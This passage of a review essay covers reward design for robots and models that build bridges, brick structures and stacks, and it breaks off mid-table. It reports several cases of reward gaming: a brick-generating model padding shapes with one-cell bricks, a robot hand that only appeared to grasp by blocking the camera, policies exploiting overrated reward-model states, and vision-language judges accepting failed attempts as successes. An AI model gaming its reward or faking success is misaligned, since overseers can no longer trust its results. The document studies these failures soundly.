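where V is the total future reward the agent expects from a state, r is the reward it receives, and s′ is the state that follows s. A large value means that the structure turned out much better or worse than expected. Early in training, these were mostly scenes of scattered blocks, and later they were long bridges that were nearly complete. The approach resembles the partly completed starts that helped the Lego stackers, except that nobody has to supply a demonstration or a trained controller. The researchers also had the network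 learn to work out, from the scenes before and after a move, which action had been taken. Removing either addition made the results much worse.

The reward and the blocks changed together, so the failure of the old method does not show how much the reward for partial bridges had helped. A more informative comparison in this study kept the reward fixed and changed the simulator. As before, the agent first learned with blocks that moved to their positions without an arm. When a simulated arm then carried out its instructions, only 22.4 per cent of attempts succeeded. The agent often selected a block that lay too close to another for the gripper to pick up.

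Li, Kong and colleagues continued training with the simulated arm, without adding a penalty for impossible grasps. Whenever the arm could not find a collision-free path, the simulator restored the scene to its state before the attempt, so an impossible request used up one of the 30 steps without advancing the bridge. Success rose to 71.8 per cent. The original reward was enough once the simulator included the gripper, because an agent could then finish a bridge only through moves the gripper could make. Using the arm from early in training, in a growing share of the moves, produced a success rate of only 47.2 per cent, possibly because the agent explored too little.

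A real robot arm also built a bridge across a 65-centimetre gap, with three 20-centimetre piers, two 24-centimetre deck blocks and two 14-centimetre blocks to fill the spaces. The researchers again do not report a success rate for the robot. They show one failure in simulation, in which the agent dropped a block from above and knocked down part of its bridge. The agent cleared the rubble and started again, but ran out of time.

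### Bricks that have to interlock

Toy bricks make it easier to vary the reward, because a program can check overlaps and connections exactly. BrickGPT, a language model introduced in 2025, writes a structure as a list of bricks, one at a time. According to *Rollback-Free Stable Brick Structures Generation* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), whenever a brick collides with another or makes the structure unstable, the program discards it and tries again, going back several bricks if necessary. This requires repeated physics calculations while the model is designing. Xu and colleagues wanted a model that would get the structure right in one pass, so for their model, STABLE, they moved the checks into the training reward.

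Each structure occupies a grid of 20 × 20 × 20 cells, and the model receives a target shape as a list of filled cells. It first learned to imitate 42,604 examples derived from stable structures. Imitation taught it the shape but not how to build. Its structures matched the targets fairly well, yet every one of them contained overlapping bricks, and they used about 660 bricks on average. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning with four terms:

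- **Collision:** −2 for each cell that more than one brick occupies, down to a minimum of −10.
- **Shape:** 5 times the shape overlap, which is the number of cells filled in both the structure and the target divided by the number filled in either.
- **Interlocking:** 3 times the fraction of bricks above the ground layer that rest on at least two bricks below.
- **Connectivity:** 2 times the fraction of filled cells that belong to the main part of the structure resting on the ground.

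The model receives the last two only if nothing overlaps and every brick is inside the grid.

The first doubly occupied cell lowers the reward by about 6.1 points, more than the maximum shape reward. The collision penalty accounts for 2 of these points, equivalent to 0.4 of shape overlap. The other 4.1 or so come from losing the interlocking and connectivity rewards, based on the finished model's average scores. The second collision deducts only 2 more points, and from the sixth onwards collisions deduct nothing because the penalty has reached its limit.

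### Removing one term at a time

Xu and colleagues trained further versions from the same starting model with some of the reward terms removed. The experiments with glue penalties and the two bridge rewards could not provide this kind of comparison.

| Terms removed | Structures without collisions | Shape overlap | Filled cells in the main part | Interlocked bricks | Average number of bricks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
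| None | 99% | 0.907 | 97% | 72% | 217 |
| Collision | 72% | 0.897 | 91% | 73% | 247 |
| Connectivity | 93% | 0.919 | 73% | 71% | 230 |
| Connectivity and interlocking | 96% | 0.978 | 46% | 7% | 387 |

The last version matched the target shape best but was the worst construction. Xu and colleagues observed that it exploited the shape reward by filling the target with many bricks that each covered only one cell. The interlocking reward discourages such bricks because they cannot rest on two others. With that reward but no connectivity term, the average number of bricks stayed at 230. With the full reward, the model lost about 0.36 points of shape reward and gained roughly 3 points for interlocking and connectivity. This is a small, measured example of the trade-off Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell predict, in which optimisation sacrifices whatever the reward leaves out.

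Removing the interlocking and connectivity rewards also reduced the share of structures that stayed inside the grid, from 100 per cent under the full reward to 76 per cent. The agent had needed to stay inside only to receive those two rewards. The version without a collision penalty still avoided collisions 72 per cent of the time, probably because any collision would have lost it both rewards.

The cap on the penalty may also have mattered, because the penalty stops growing once a structure has five doubly occupied cells and so gives the model no reason to avoid more. The version trained only on shape and collisions averaged 12.5 such cells per structure, although 96 per cent of its structures had none, so the other 4 per cent must have averaged around 300.

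### Can a connected, interlocked structure fall over?

None of the four terms measures balance. For example, two bricks, each one cell wide and two deep, can sit side by side on the ground with a brick six cells long and two deep laid across them, flush at one end. The upper brick rests on two others and everything is connected, so the structure gets the maximum score for interlocking and connectivity. The structure's centre of mass is 2.5 cells from the supported end, but the base extends only 2 cells, so it topples unless something holds the base down.

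The shape term offers some protection against toppling. If every brick has the same density, a structure that fills exactly the same cells as its target has the same centre of mass and footprint. The targets came from structures that had passed a stability test, so a perfect copy that holds together should not topple. But the copies are not perfect, and a joint in the middle can still pull apart under a heavy overhang. The shape term would also offer no protection if a user supplied an unbalanced target.

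Xu and colleagues tested stability separately, after training. An optimisation program gave each brick a score, with higher values meaning greater stability. The finished model averaged 1.000 overall and 1.000 for the weakest brick in each structure. The imitation-only model averaged 0.947 and 0.228 on the same two measures, and BrickGPT, with its checks and retries, averaged 0.983 and 0.781.

The perfect scores are less conclusive than they look. By another measure in the same study, only 49 per cent of the finished model's structures were fully connected. The 97 per cent in the table is the share of filled cells in the main part, so many structures must have had a few stray bricks. A brick floating in mid-air can hardly be stable, so the stability averages probably cover only structures counted as valid and leave out many of the disconnected ones. Xu and colleagues do not define "valid".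 They acknowledge that their rewards ignore friction, deformation and outside forces.

STABLE took 58 seconds per structure, compared with 895 for BrickGPT with retries. Its shape overlap was also higher, at 0.907 against 0.349, but BrickGPT was designed to work from written descriptions, so a test of copying exact shapes puts it at a disadvantage. Moving the checks into training saves time on every design but removes the final inspection, which matters if the user intends to build the structure. A user can still run the stability test once on the finished structure and discard the design if it fails.

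### Language models that build bridges under load

*BuildArena* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tests bridges under load, which the earlier bridge tests did not do. It asks language models to build in Besiege, a game in which players assemble machines from standard parts and run them in simulated physics. In the bridge task, the simulator gradually increases the weight on the structure, and the bridge succeeds if it holds a minimum load without collapsing or losing its balance. The models are not trained on this score. They receive the task in words, build step by step, and get an error message whenever a part overlaps another or attaches to an occupied face.

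GPT-5, the strongest of the nine leading models tested, succeeded in 85.9 per cent of 64 runs at the narrowest gap, 59.4 per cent at the middle one and 10.9 per cent at the widest. As the gap widened, its average bridge grew from 40 parts to 116, and the average load its bridges held fell from 325 to 25 in the game's units. No other model crossed the widest gap in more than 3.1 per cent of runs. Newer models have since replaced these, so the figures are a better guide to the difficulty of the task than to what current models can do.

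Several models reinforced their bridges with trusses like those on steel railway bridges, without having been shown an example. Others attached wheels, which brake automatically in Besiege. The models' stated reason was that the brakes would steady the bridge. Xia and colleagues regard this as creative exploration. Wheels were permitted parts and braking is one of their normal features, so the case resembles the use of sticky blocks more than a simulator exploit. Whether the design would work outside the game depends on how realistic the brakes are. If they hold more firmly than a real wheel could, the design relies on a simulation error, even though the language model broke no rule.

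Showing the models a good answer did not help. GPT-5's success at the narrowest gap fell to 65.6 per cent when the instructions included a bridge that had held a load of 1,000. Xia and colleagues suggest that the models tried to copy the example instead of designing for the task. Simulator results were more useful, and models that received them after a failure at the same level corrected all the failed designs within five rounds. A bridge revised this way has passed that test, but it might still collapse under a load in another place.

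### Training a language model on a machine's performance

In *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the same game to train a model directly on the score. They first trained an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, on 9,982 working machines designed by a stronger model, and then applied reinforcement learning. The reward was the machine's performance, or zero if its parts overlapped or failed to attach. A vehicle's performance was the distance it travelled in the right direction, and a catapult's depended on how far and how high it threw the boulder.

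The reward for throwing includes constraints that penalise rolling or carrying the boulder, because a machine could move it a long way by either method. Each machine also settles under gravity before its motors start. Sims took the same precaution with his tall creatures, and it should reduce any benefit a vehicle could gain from toppling forwards. Zhang, Huang and colleagues foresaw the risk of rolling and carrying, but they do not say whether they observed either before the penalties were in place.

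Training reliably improved the best machine in a batch but not the batch average. The researchers also compared the usual training objective, which rewards the model for each design's own score, with one that rewards it for the best of several attempts. The model found high-scoring machines more effectively with the second objective. That objective suits a designer who can simulate every candidate and keep one, but it rewards the model less for making each design dependable. A robot that builds the first design it receives needs that dependability.

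The machines became less varied during training. The model adjusted supports, angles and positions but rarely switched to a different mechanism. In a small comparison, people new to the game also struggled, but they alternated between quick trials and complete redesigns, while the language models tended to keep repairing their first idea. Zhang, Huang and colleagues found that the score alone was little help with those repairs, because it could be used to rank the candidates but often didn't show which joint, support or part had failed. Models improved more when they also received a record of what the machine had done, such as which direction it moved and which parts broke.

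## Rewards learned from people and images or written by language models

People can often recognise a well-built tower even when they can't list everything that makes it well built. Designers use this ability to create a learned reward by training a model on human judgements, demonstrations or images to produce the number the agent maximises. If the examples show towers that stand unaided, the model may learn to reward release and balance even though nobody wrote a rule for either. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learned rewards as an alternative to anticipating every loophole, but warn that agents can game them too.

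### How a model learns a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Their reward model gives every step of a clip a number. If the numbers add up to A for one clip and B for the other, the model predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

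P = eᴬ / (eᴬ + eᴮ)

If two clips have equal total reward, the predicted chance that a person will prefer either one is 50 per cent. If one clip's total is higher by 2, the predicted chance that a person will prefer it is about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit the choices people made. Meanwhile, the agent learns from the current version of the reward, and its new behaviour supplies the next clips for people to compare.

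Designers can use demonstrations instead of the comparisons. They train the model to distinguish a demonstrator's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent receives more reward when the two are hard to tell apart. Designers can also label finished attempts as successes or failures and train the model to predict the label.

A reward model is reliable only in situations like those in its training data, and a policy trained on it soon reaches others. Early clips might show only an arm waving above the table, so nobody has yet judged a brick balanced on the robot's knuckle. If the model overrates that state, the policy earns more reward there and keeps returning. It avoids states the model underrates, so training concentrates the agent's behaviour on the model's overestimates.

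When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and maximising it sometimes led to bizarre behaviour. Asking for comparisons throughout training prevented agents from exploiting such weaknesses.

### A hand that only appeared to grasp

OpenAI's announcement *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The reward did not require the hand to touch the object. The evaluators were judging a flat image, in which a hand around an object and a hand some distance in front of it can look the same.

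If evaluators cannot tell a real grasp from a fake one, they will prefer each about half the time, and the reward model fits those choices best by giving both the same reward. Hovering is easier than grasping, so a learning agent is likely to find it first and gets no extra reward for going on to grasp the object. Even giving the reward model the exact distance between each finger and the object would not have helped. It would have learned to ignore the distance, because the evaluators' choices didn't depend on it.

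Krakovna and colleagues recommend additional feedback when an agent exploits a reward model. That works if the evaluators can see the mistake, but more comparisons from the same camera would only have reinforced their false impression that the robot was grasping the object. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. A second camera at right angles to the first would also show the gap between the hand and the object, and sensors in the fingertips would measure contact directly. Stacking has the same problem, since a block held just in front of a tower can look as if it is resting on top.

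### Demonstrations and irrelevant details

Adversarial imitation trains two networks, an agent and a discriminator, against each other. The discriminator estimates the probability D that an image comes from a demonstration rather than the agent. The agent's reward is −log(1 − D), which is about 0.1 when D is 0.1 and about 2.3 when D is 0.9. The agent therefore learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as demonstrations.

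In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019), Żołna, Reed and colleagues found that discriminators often relied on details irrelevant to the task. They trained simulated arms on tasks that included lifting and stacking blocks, with 100 human demonstrations for each task. When they added two extra blocks to the lifting task, the discriminator memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations and could identify a demonstration perfectly, whatever the arm was doing. The agent had no control over where the blocks started, so lifting one did little to raise its reward.

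Two checks support this explanation. Agents did much better when the researchers started their training episodes from the positions in the demonstrations, which made the memorised positions useless to the discriminator. The discriminator also classified 25 new demonstrations as the agent's work. It therefore rejected good behaviour, the opposite of the error with the hovering hand. Żołna and colleagues report no false successes, such as a fallen tower that earned full reward, but a reward that barely depends on whether a block has left the table does not test whether a tower stands.

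The problem gets worse as the agent improves. At first, its images differ from the demonstrations mainly because its block is still on the table. Once the agent lifts the block reliably, only irrelevant differences remain. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) warns that associations based on such differences can lead an agent to settle on behaviour that is meaningless for the task.

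Żołna and colleagues made two changes. They first ended each episode soon after the agent began to score well, so the discriminator had few of the agent's successes to distinguish from the demonstrator's. With this change alone, agents scored only about 30 out of a possible 200 in the lifting task with extra blocks. The researchers then added a check on the first 10 images of each episode, which show the scene before the arm has done anything useful. If the discriminator can distinguish demonstrator from agent in those images, it must be using irrelevant details, and training discourages it from using them. With both changes, the agents scored about 180 in the lifting task and also reached the level of the human demonstrators at stacking.

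Ending episodes early carries a risk for construction that the study did not test. An agent still holding the top of its tower in the gripper might also score well enough to end the episode. The discriminator would then receive few of the images that could train it to distinguish a held tower from a free one. The difference may also be too small to show in the camera images, which were 64 pixels wide. If an image spanned the 35-centimetre workspace exactly, each pixel would cover about 5 millimetres, and a gripper that had opened by 2 millimetres would look closed.

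### Sketching progress on a real robot

In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) asked people to grade videos for a stacking task with a real arm. As they moved through a video, annotators drew a curve between 0 and 1 to show how far the task had progressed at each moment, with a band at the top for moments when the goal was achieved.

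Annotators agreed about which moments were better but used the scale differently, so the researchers trained the model to rank moments within the same video. If a sketch placed one moment more than 0.2 above another, the model had to score it at least 0.1 higher. It also had to give at least 0.9 to moments marked as successes and no more than 0.7 to the rest. Sketching can also handle bad demonstrations. About 15 per cent of the human demonstrations failed, and annotators could give those lower scores, whereas adversarial imitation treats every demonstration as something to copy.

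Early policies often exploited what Cabi and colleagues call delusions, undesired behaviours to which the reward model had given high rewards. Annotators sketched rewards for some of the episodes with these behaviours, and the researchers retrained the reward model and then the policy. They typically did this two or three times per task. In their stacking examples, the first agent picked up the green block and dropped it, the second tried to put it on the red one, and the third succeeded. Each round also added robot data for training the policy, so correcting the reward may not explain all of the improvement.

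The researchers sketched stacking rewards for 1,201 episodes and used the resulting model to score about 38,000. The final agent stacked successfully in 60 per cent of trials with ordinary blocks, and in 40 per cent both with harder arrangements and with unfamiliar objects. Each figure comes from only 10 starting positions. A human operator judged the results, so errors in the reward model could not inflate them. Cabi and colleagues do not report how often the model accepted a failed stack, so it is unclear how many of the agent's failures came from the reward and how many from a lack of skill.

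Their reward model scores each moment separately from camera images and the arm's sensor readings, so it cannot directly detect whether a block is still moving. A fall near the end of an episode reduces the agent's reward only slightly, as with Li and colleagues' simulated towers.

Cabi and colleagues also collected human feedback during training on an assembly task, inserting a USB key into a port. They began with 100 sketched demonstrations, and a person added about 65 more sketches while the robot practised. The robot's success rate passed 80 per cent within eight hours. A person watching the robot learn can correct an error in the learned reward before the policy has exploited it for long.

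### Vision-language models as judges

Sketching every new task takes time, so researchers increasingly give the recording to a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two such models to rate a whole episode from 1 to 5. In simulated manipulation tasks, agents learned faster from learned progress scores like these than from learned success-or-failure labels. More accurate reward models also led to better policies (correlation 0.83). On a real robot, the larger of the two models improved learning more than Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 did, though rewards given by people still worked better.

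Accuracy in that correlation is the average gap between predicted and true ratings on held-out episodes. This average can hide the errors that most affect a policy. A judge that rates one failed episode in 100 as 5 instead of 1 has an average error of 0.04. Another that rates 10 episodes in 100 one point too low has an average error of 0.10, so it looks worse. The first judge is still more dangerous if the robot can repeat the overrated failure at will.

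Training examples also limit what a judge can learn to recognise. Most existing robot videos show successes, so Lee and colleagues created examples of failure from them by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. A stacking video that stops just before the gripper opens could teach the model that the robot must release the object. But shortening a video of a successful stack can't show a tower toppling after release, so the model has to learn about such collapses from real failures. The data set includes some recordings from robot trials that can supply them.

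*Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) reports that two general-purpose robot policies never stacked one cube on another in simulation. One often grasped the cube but failed to place or release it precisely, so it fell. A judge that scores the approach would reward many of these near misses.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how often 13 models correctly judged the outcomes of 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. It scored them by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes a model accepts and the share of failures it rejects, so guessing scores 0.50.

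| Judge | Average over sources | Tabletop tasks, including stacking | Contact-rich assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Guardian, built to detect failures | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

The assembly recordings show people steering a robot arm to fit parts to a task board or remove them, and they include failed grasps, alignments and releases. No model scored above 0.60 at judging them in the main test. Newer models may do better, since the best model in the table dates from 2025. There are only 124 assembly recordings, so small differences between models' scores on them mean little.

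If a judge with a score of 0.60 accepts 90 per cent of successes, it rejects only 30 per cent of failures. Suppose a robot early in training succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts. This judge would reward 9 successes and 63 failures, so seven-eighths of the rewards would go to failed assemblies. On FailBench's 30 scripted failures in household kitchens, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 60 per cent in the main test and 43 per cent in a later run with more deterministic settings.

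Navasardyan and colleagues read some of the reasoning that Gemma-4-31B-it wrote before its answers, and found that it tended to assume success unless something proved otherwise. For one failed stack, the reasoning concluded that there was no reason to believe the attempt had failed. The model also classified a bolt as inserted after the robot had carried it to the hole and given it half a turn. In another case, some grapes appeared to be in the gripper in one camera view, but two other views showed them still on the table, and the model again answered success. This resembles the hovering hand, except that the model already had the views that exposed the mistake. The researchers inspected these cases informally, so they do not show how common each error is.

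Simple remedies have helped only a little. Cropping the images to the spot that decides the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's average score from 0.773 to 0.797 and its assembly score from 0.567 to 0.591. A majority vote of the three best judges reached 0.55 on assembly. Longer reasoning is unlikely to solve the problem, since Gemma's reasoning was longer for wrong answers than for right ones.

All five models trained to detect robot failures scored below the general models they were built from, though for two of them the gap was negligible. Lee and colleagues' RoboReward-8B scored 0.62, compared with 0.68 for its starting model. On their own benchmark, however, their two models ranked first and fourth of 22. That benchmark uses a rating from 1 to 5, so FailBench's yes-or-no question may put RoboReward-8B at a disadvantage.

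These judges can check whether the robot has let go if the camera shows its fingers clearly, and whether the structure is at rest if the recording continues for long enough. Contact is harder to check, though force sensors or microphones might help. Four of FailBench's sources recorded force or sound, but the researchers tested the judges on images alone. The judges also cannot touch the structure, so a tower that would fall at the slightest nudge can look as good as a secure one.

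### Reward code written by language models

A language model can instead write the reward as a program, which the agent maximises like any hand-written formula. In *Eureka* (2023), an early example, GPT-4 wrote several candidate rewards for each task, and the system trained an agent in simulation with each one. GPT-4 then used the results to revise the code. The final rewards matched or beat those written by people on every task in one simulated benchmark and on 15 of 20 robot-hand tasks in another. Most of them correlated only weakly with the human rewards, so similarity to an expert's reward is a poor test of how good a generated one is.

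A search like this ranks candidate rewards by some measure of success, and a condition missing from that measure can disappear from the final reward even if the language model proposed it. For example, if the measure checks only the blocks' final positions, a reward that also requires the robot to let go of the blocks can rank below one that doesn't, because letting go sometimes knocks the tower over.

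A designer can read generated code but not a neural network. In a simulator, a few lines can test for release by checking that no finger touches a block, for contact by checking which blocks touch each other, and for rest by requiring every block to stay still for two seconds after the hand withdraws. An engineer with a list of these conditions can see whether the code omits one, and can also spot any per-step bonus that might encourage delay. On a real robot, though, the program has to infer contact and movement from cameras and other sensors, so it can make the same mistakes as the visual judges.

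### Conditions that the examples do not show

Learned rewards are most useful where people can recognize success but would struggle to define it. Cabi and colleagues' robot stacked objects of various shapes without anyone writing a rule for where each could rest safely. In Żołna and colleagues' simulations, agents with the learned reward mastered stacking, while agents given the same demonstrations and the true reward for a finished stack learned only to lift. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the true reward omitted nothing and the learned one did better by giving more guidance along the way.

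A model can learn that a condition matters only if the condition varies across the examples and is visible in the evidence. If every successful tower in the data has a wide base and every failure comes from a missed grasp, the model can't learn from the data that a narrow base is risky. A person can imagine a tower falling and write a rule for it without an example, so a designer who knows that friction or balance matters should still test for it explicitly.

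Some conditions that affect stability are not visible in images. *Preference-Based Long-Horizon Robotic Stacking with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) considers boxes that look identical but have different contents. Suppose a robot leaves a 30-centimetre box overhanging its support by 8 centimetres. If the contents are evenly spread, the centre of mass is 15 centimetres from the overhanging end and the box stays put. If they have shifted so that the centre of mass is only 5 centimetres from that end, the box tips. The two cases look the same in an image taken while the gripper is still holding the box.

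Designers can recover some of this information by testing a structure before they label it. If a person waits ten seconds and gently pushes the tower before marking it as a success, the label reflects its stability, and the model can learn which visible features tend to precede a fall. For boxes that look identical, the robot needs another measurement, such as the force and torque at its wrist as it lifts each one.

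## Trials with real robots and real blocks

In a physical trial, a structure can fall for a reason that nobody thought to include in the reward or the simulator. Wang and colleagues give the most detailed account of such trials with a learned building policy, and they report the result of every task they tried, including failures.

### What the policy was rewarded for

Each of the 15 tasks has one or more target points that the structure must reach and square obstacles that it must not touch. The policy builds with square and trapezoidal blocks in a vertical plane ten block widths wide and ten high. A 64 × 64 pixel image represents this plane, and the reward for a block is the sum of the values of the pixels it covers. Values rise gently towards each target and then sharply at the target. The penalty for material is 5/4,096 per pixel.

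A square block covers about 1 per cent of the image, so its material penalty is 5 × 0.01 = 0.05. The size of this penalty relative to the reward for reaching a target depends on how the pixel values are scaled. Suppose the gentle and sharp parts each add up to 1 over the whole image. A square block centred on a target then adds about 1.1 to the total reward after the penalty, and a block more than about 1.5 widths away lowers the total. Most blocks in a tall structure would therefore lower the total, and the policy would place them only to reach the reward at the top.

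Because the filter removes unstable placements in advance, the policy never sees a structure fall during training.

Wang and colleagues trained five policies from different random starting points, which solved 13 or 14 of the 15 tasks on average. For the robot, they chose a version of one policy, saved partway through training, that solved all 15. This was sensible, because a task that fails in simulation isn't worth trying with real blocks, but it means the robot used an unusually good policy.

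### Twelve tasks in 24 attempts

An ABB arm with a suction gripper placed 3D-printed blocks, each marked with a pattern that a camera could locate. After every placement, the camera measured the block's actual position, and the policy chose its next move based on the measured structure. In tasks 3 and 12, the robot reached the targets with a different structure from the simulated one because the policy had adapted to earlier placement errors.

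The robot completed 12 of the 14 tasks it tried, 10 of them on the first attempt. Twelve of its 24 attempts failed, and two tasks accounted for 10 of those failures.

| Task | Successful attempts | Average placement error | Largest placement error | What went wrong | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.03 | 0.06 | The gripper could not place the fifth block without a collision | Model |
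| 7 | 0 of 6 | 0.04 | 0.09 | Small errors accumulated until the policy could not recover | Execution |
| 9 | 1 of 2 | 0.02 | 0.05 | The structure fell after a slight disturbance | Reward |
| 11 | 1 of 2 | 0.03 | 0.05 | The structure fell after a slight disturbance | Reward |
| 13 | Not tried | – | – | The researchers judged the design too marginal to build | Reward |

The errors are fractions of a block. Failures are classified as reward, model or execution failures using the earlier definitions. Wang and colleagues instead group them under accumulated error, the limits of the stability test and the limits of the hardware.

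Placement error alone does not explain which tasks failed. The largest errors in tasks 1, 3 and 5 were 0.08 of a block, and all three tasks succeeded at the first attempt. The structures in tasks 9 and 11 each fell once, although no error exceeded 0.05. The error measurements are also somewhat uncertain, because a marker attached crookedly would distort both the measurement and the placement.

### Why the other attempts failed

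Task 4 failed for the same reason each time, which suggests a systematic fault rather than imprecise handling. The simulator put blocks directly into position, so it accepted a placement that the real gripper could not make. The missing precondition was room for the gripper, but simulating the gripper might have fixed this without changing the reward, as it largely did for the bridge builder of Li, Kong and colleagues.

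Task 7 required a long sequence of placements. The average error was 0.04, no worse than in task 1, but each new block rests against an earlier one, so placement errors add up. Ten errors of 0.04 in the same direction would move the last block by 0.4 of its width, and ten in random directions would typically move it by about 0.13. The policy can detect this drift through the camera, but it has only five positions available along each line of contact, and these are probably too far apart to correct a drift of a few hundredths.

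The failure began with execution, but it was harder to correct because training assumed perfect placement, so the policy had never practised recovering from a misplaced block. The policy may also be fragile in general, since moving the targets and obstacles slightly in simulation reduced its success rate to between 75 and 80 per cent.

The failures in **Tasks 9 and 11** are the hardest to classify as reward or model errors. Wang and colleagues blame the stability test, which answers only yes or no and so cannot identify a structure that will collapse at a slight disturbance. They plan to look for a more accurate test, but the existing one may have been right that the blocks could balance. If so, a more accurate test would pass the same designs unless it also measured the margin or simulated disturbances. This system uses the test as a filter in place of a stability term in the reward, and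 neither the filter nor the reward requires any margin, so the omission counts as a reward error. If the real blocks had less friction than the test assumed, or slightly rounded edges, the falls would instead be model errors.

Task 13 has the same fault, but a person noticed it before the robot started building. In the simulated design, block 8 stays up only because blocks 3 and 4 press against it. Wang and colleagues judged that a small disturbance could easily dislodge it. Counting this task as a failure lowers the success rate from 12 of 14 to 12 of 15.

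Every design was a genuine attempt to reach the targets, and the policy did not exploit a loophole in any of these tasks. However, three of the designs relied on a balance too delicate for real blocks.

### Did the charge for material thin the margins?

Based on the earlier argument about building at the edge of collapse, the charge may have led to the marginal designs in tasks 9, 11 and 13. This is a conjecture, because Wang and colleagues did not train a policy without the charge or measure how the margins changed as the structures shrank.

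Discounting may be a stronger incentive to use fewer blocks than the penalty of 0.05 per block. Each extra block delays the reward for reaching the target by one step, which reduces that reward by a tenth at a discount factor of 0.9. On the scaling assumed above, the reduction is about 0.11, or twice the penalty. Discounting would still discourage extra blocks if the penalty were removed.

The tasks themselves could also be responsible. If only a few stable arrangements reach a target, all of them may leave little room for error. Task 9 was also difficult for a conventional search program, which found no solution within its limit of 100 expanded states. Larger structures would not necessarily be safer, since each extra block adds another chance for a placement error, and accumulated errors caused the robot to fail in task 7.

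An experiment run entirely in simulation could distinguish between these explanations by training policies with and without the penalty, at two discount factors, and measuring how far each finished structure is from tipping.

### An arch on the verge of falling

Vallat and colleagues reward their agent for each block the two robots add to the arch, in proportion to how much of a marked strip of ground the block covers. If the structure becomes unstable when a robot releases the previous block, the agent receives −1 and the episode ends. The episode ends successfully when a corner of the newest block reaches the ground.

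The reward as described includes no bonus for finishing the arch. It doesn't need one, because the agent has to add a block at every step, and reaching the ground is the way to stop without a collapse.

The delayed collapses that Vallat and colleagues warn about are harder for the agent to learn from. With their discount factor of 0.9, a penalty five steps after the mistake counts only 59% as much as an immediate one. The agent also keeps earning reward for the ground it covers in the meantime. It has to learn that the mistake was a placement that looked successful at the time.

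Vallat and colleagues' training method may unintentionally encourage some margin for placement error. The agent chooses each position partly at random to explore, so a design that stands only at one exact position will often collapse when a block shifts. A design that tolerates small shifts earns more reward on average. This resembles training with placement errors, which Wang and colleagues' policy did not have. However, Vallat and colleagues do not measure the margins of their arches.

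The simulation is less likely to reveal a slip in the last block because, as described, a robot is still holding that block when the episode ends. An arch pushes outwards at its foot, so the block could slide once the robot lets go, after the arch has already earned the reward for success. A physical trial tests this as soon as the robots withdraw.

### Low friction as a safety margin

When Vallat and colleagues varied the friction between blocks, agents earned more reward at higher friction, because more arrangements are then stable. A designer who sought only the highest return would be tempted to set friction high in simulation, but the resulting arches might slip when built with real blocks.

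For the physical arch, they used a policy trained with a friction coefficient of 0.15, half the value in their standard simulation. They do not explain the choice or report measuring the friction of the printed blocks, but a low value is cautious. Contact forces that balance the blocks at 0.15 also balance them at any higher coefficient, so an arch that passes the stability test at 0.15 will still pass if the real surfaces grip better. The low value therefore adds a safety margin against slipping without changing the reward. It protects much less against tipping, because a block balanced on its edge can fall however rough the surface is.

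The robots built one arch with camera feedback after each block and another by following a complete plan calculated in simulation. The second drifted further to one side of the intended plane, as expected without feedback. In simulation, the policy had also compensated when the researchers forced it to make different moves at the second and fourth steps. But the physical comparison consists of one arch of each kind, with photographs and no measured deviations, so the difference could be due to chance. Both arches also came from the same reward, so the comparison doesn't test whether a different reward would have produced a sturdier design.

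### Lego structures with strength in reserve

More than two decades earlier, Pablo Funes and Jordan Pollack at Brandeis University had included a safety margin in their stability test. They evolved designs for Lego structures on a computer, then built some by hand. Funes's *Reaching a target point* describes a score for bridges that depended on how close the structure came to a chosen point while supporting its own weight.

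Their program treated a structure as a network of joints, each able to resist a limited turning force. The limits came from measurements of real bricks joined by different numbers of knobs. *Modeling and the Reality Gap* explains that real bricks vary with age, dirt, temperature and humidity, so the model set each joint's strength 20 per cent below the measured value. Evolution could still load a simulated joint to its limit, but the real joint would then carry only 80 per cent of the load it was expected to bear. The filter used by Wang and colleagues has no such safety margin.

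According to the Los Angeles Times' *Researchers Building Robotic Prototypes, Lego Block by Lego Block*, the computer took a day and a half to design a two-metre bridge of more than 200 bricks. The researchers built it, and Pollack said it worked. Brandeis University's *Computer Evolution of Buildable Objects* shows another design, a crane arm evolved to lift half a kilogram, operating on a rotating base designed by people.

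*Evolving three-dimensional Lego structures* uses a more elaborate score for a table, with four objectives: the right height, a surface covering the target area, the ability to hold 50 grams anywhere on that surface, and as few bricks as possible. The last objective counted only when the table met the other three, so a design could not gain by using fewer bricks if it could no longer carry the load. The reward used by Wang and colleagues penalizes material from the first block. The later bridge reward based on surface height did not require the structure to support a weight in every position, as the table's score did.

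People assembled the Lego structures, so these trials tested the designs without a robot's placement errors. The trials support including a reserve in the checker, but accounts of a few structures that worked cannot show how often an evolved design would have failed, or whether a 20 per cent reserve was larger than necessary.

### Thousands of attempts with irregular objects

*Beyond Pick-and-Place* studied a much simpler task, stacking one object on another, but tested it far more often. An arm had 20 seconds to put a red object on a blue one, with a green object in the way. An attempt counted as successful only if the stack was there at the end, so a brief accidental stack didn't count. Each of the five sets of objects posed a different problem. The policy was trained first in simulation and then improved using recordings of 85,213 attempts by real robots.

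| Set | Main difficulty | Real success after simulation only | Real success after training on real attempts |
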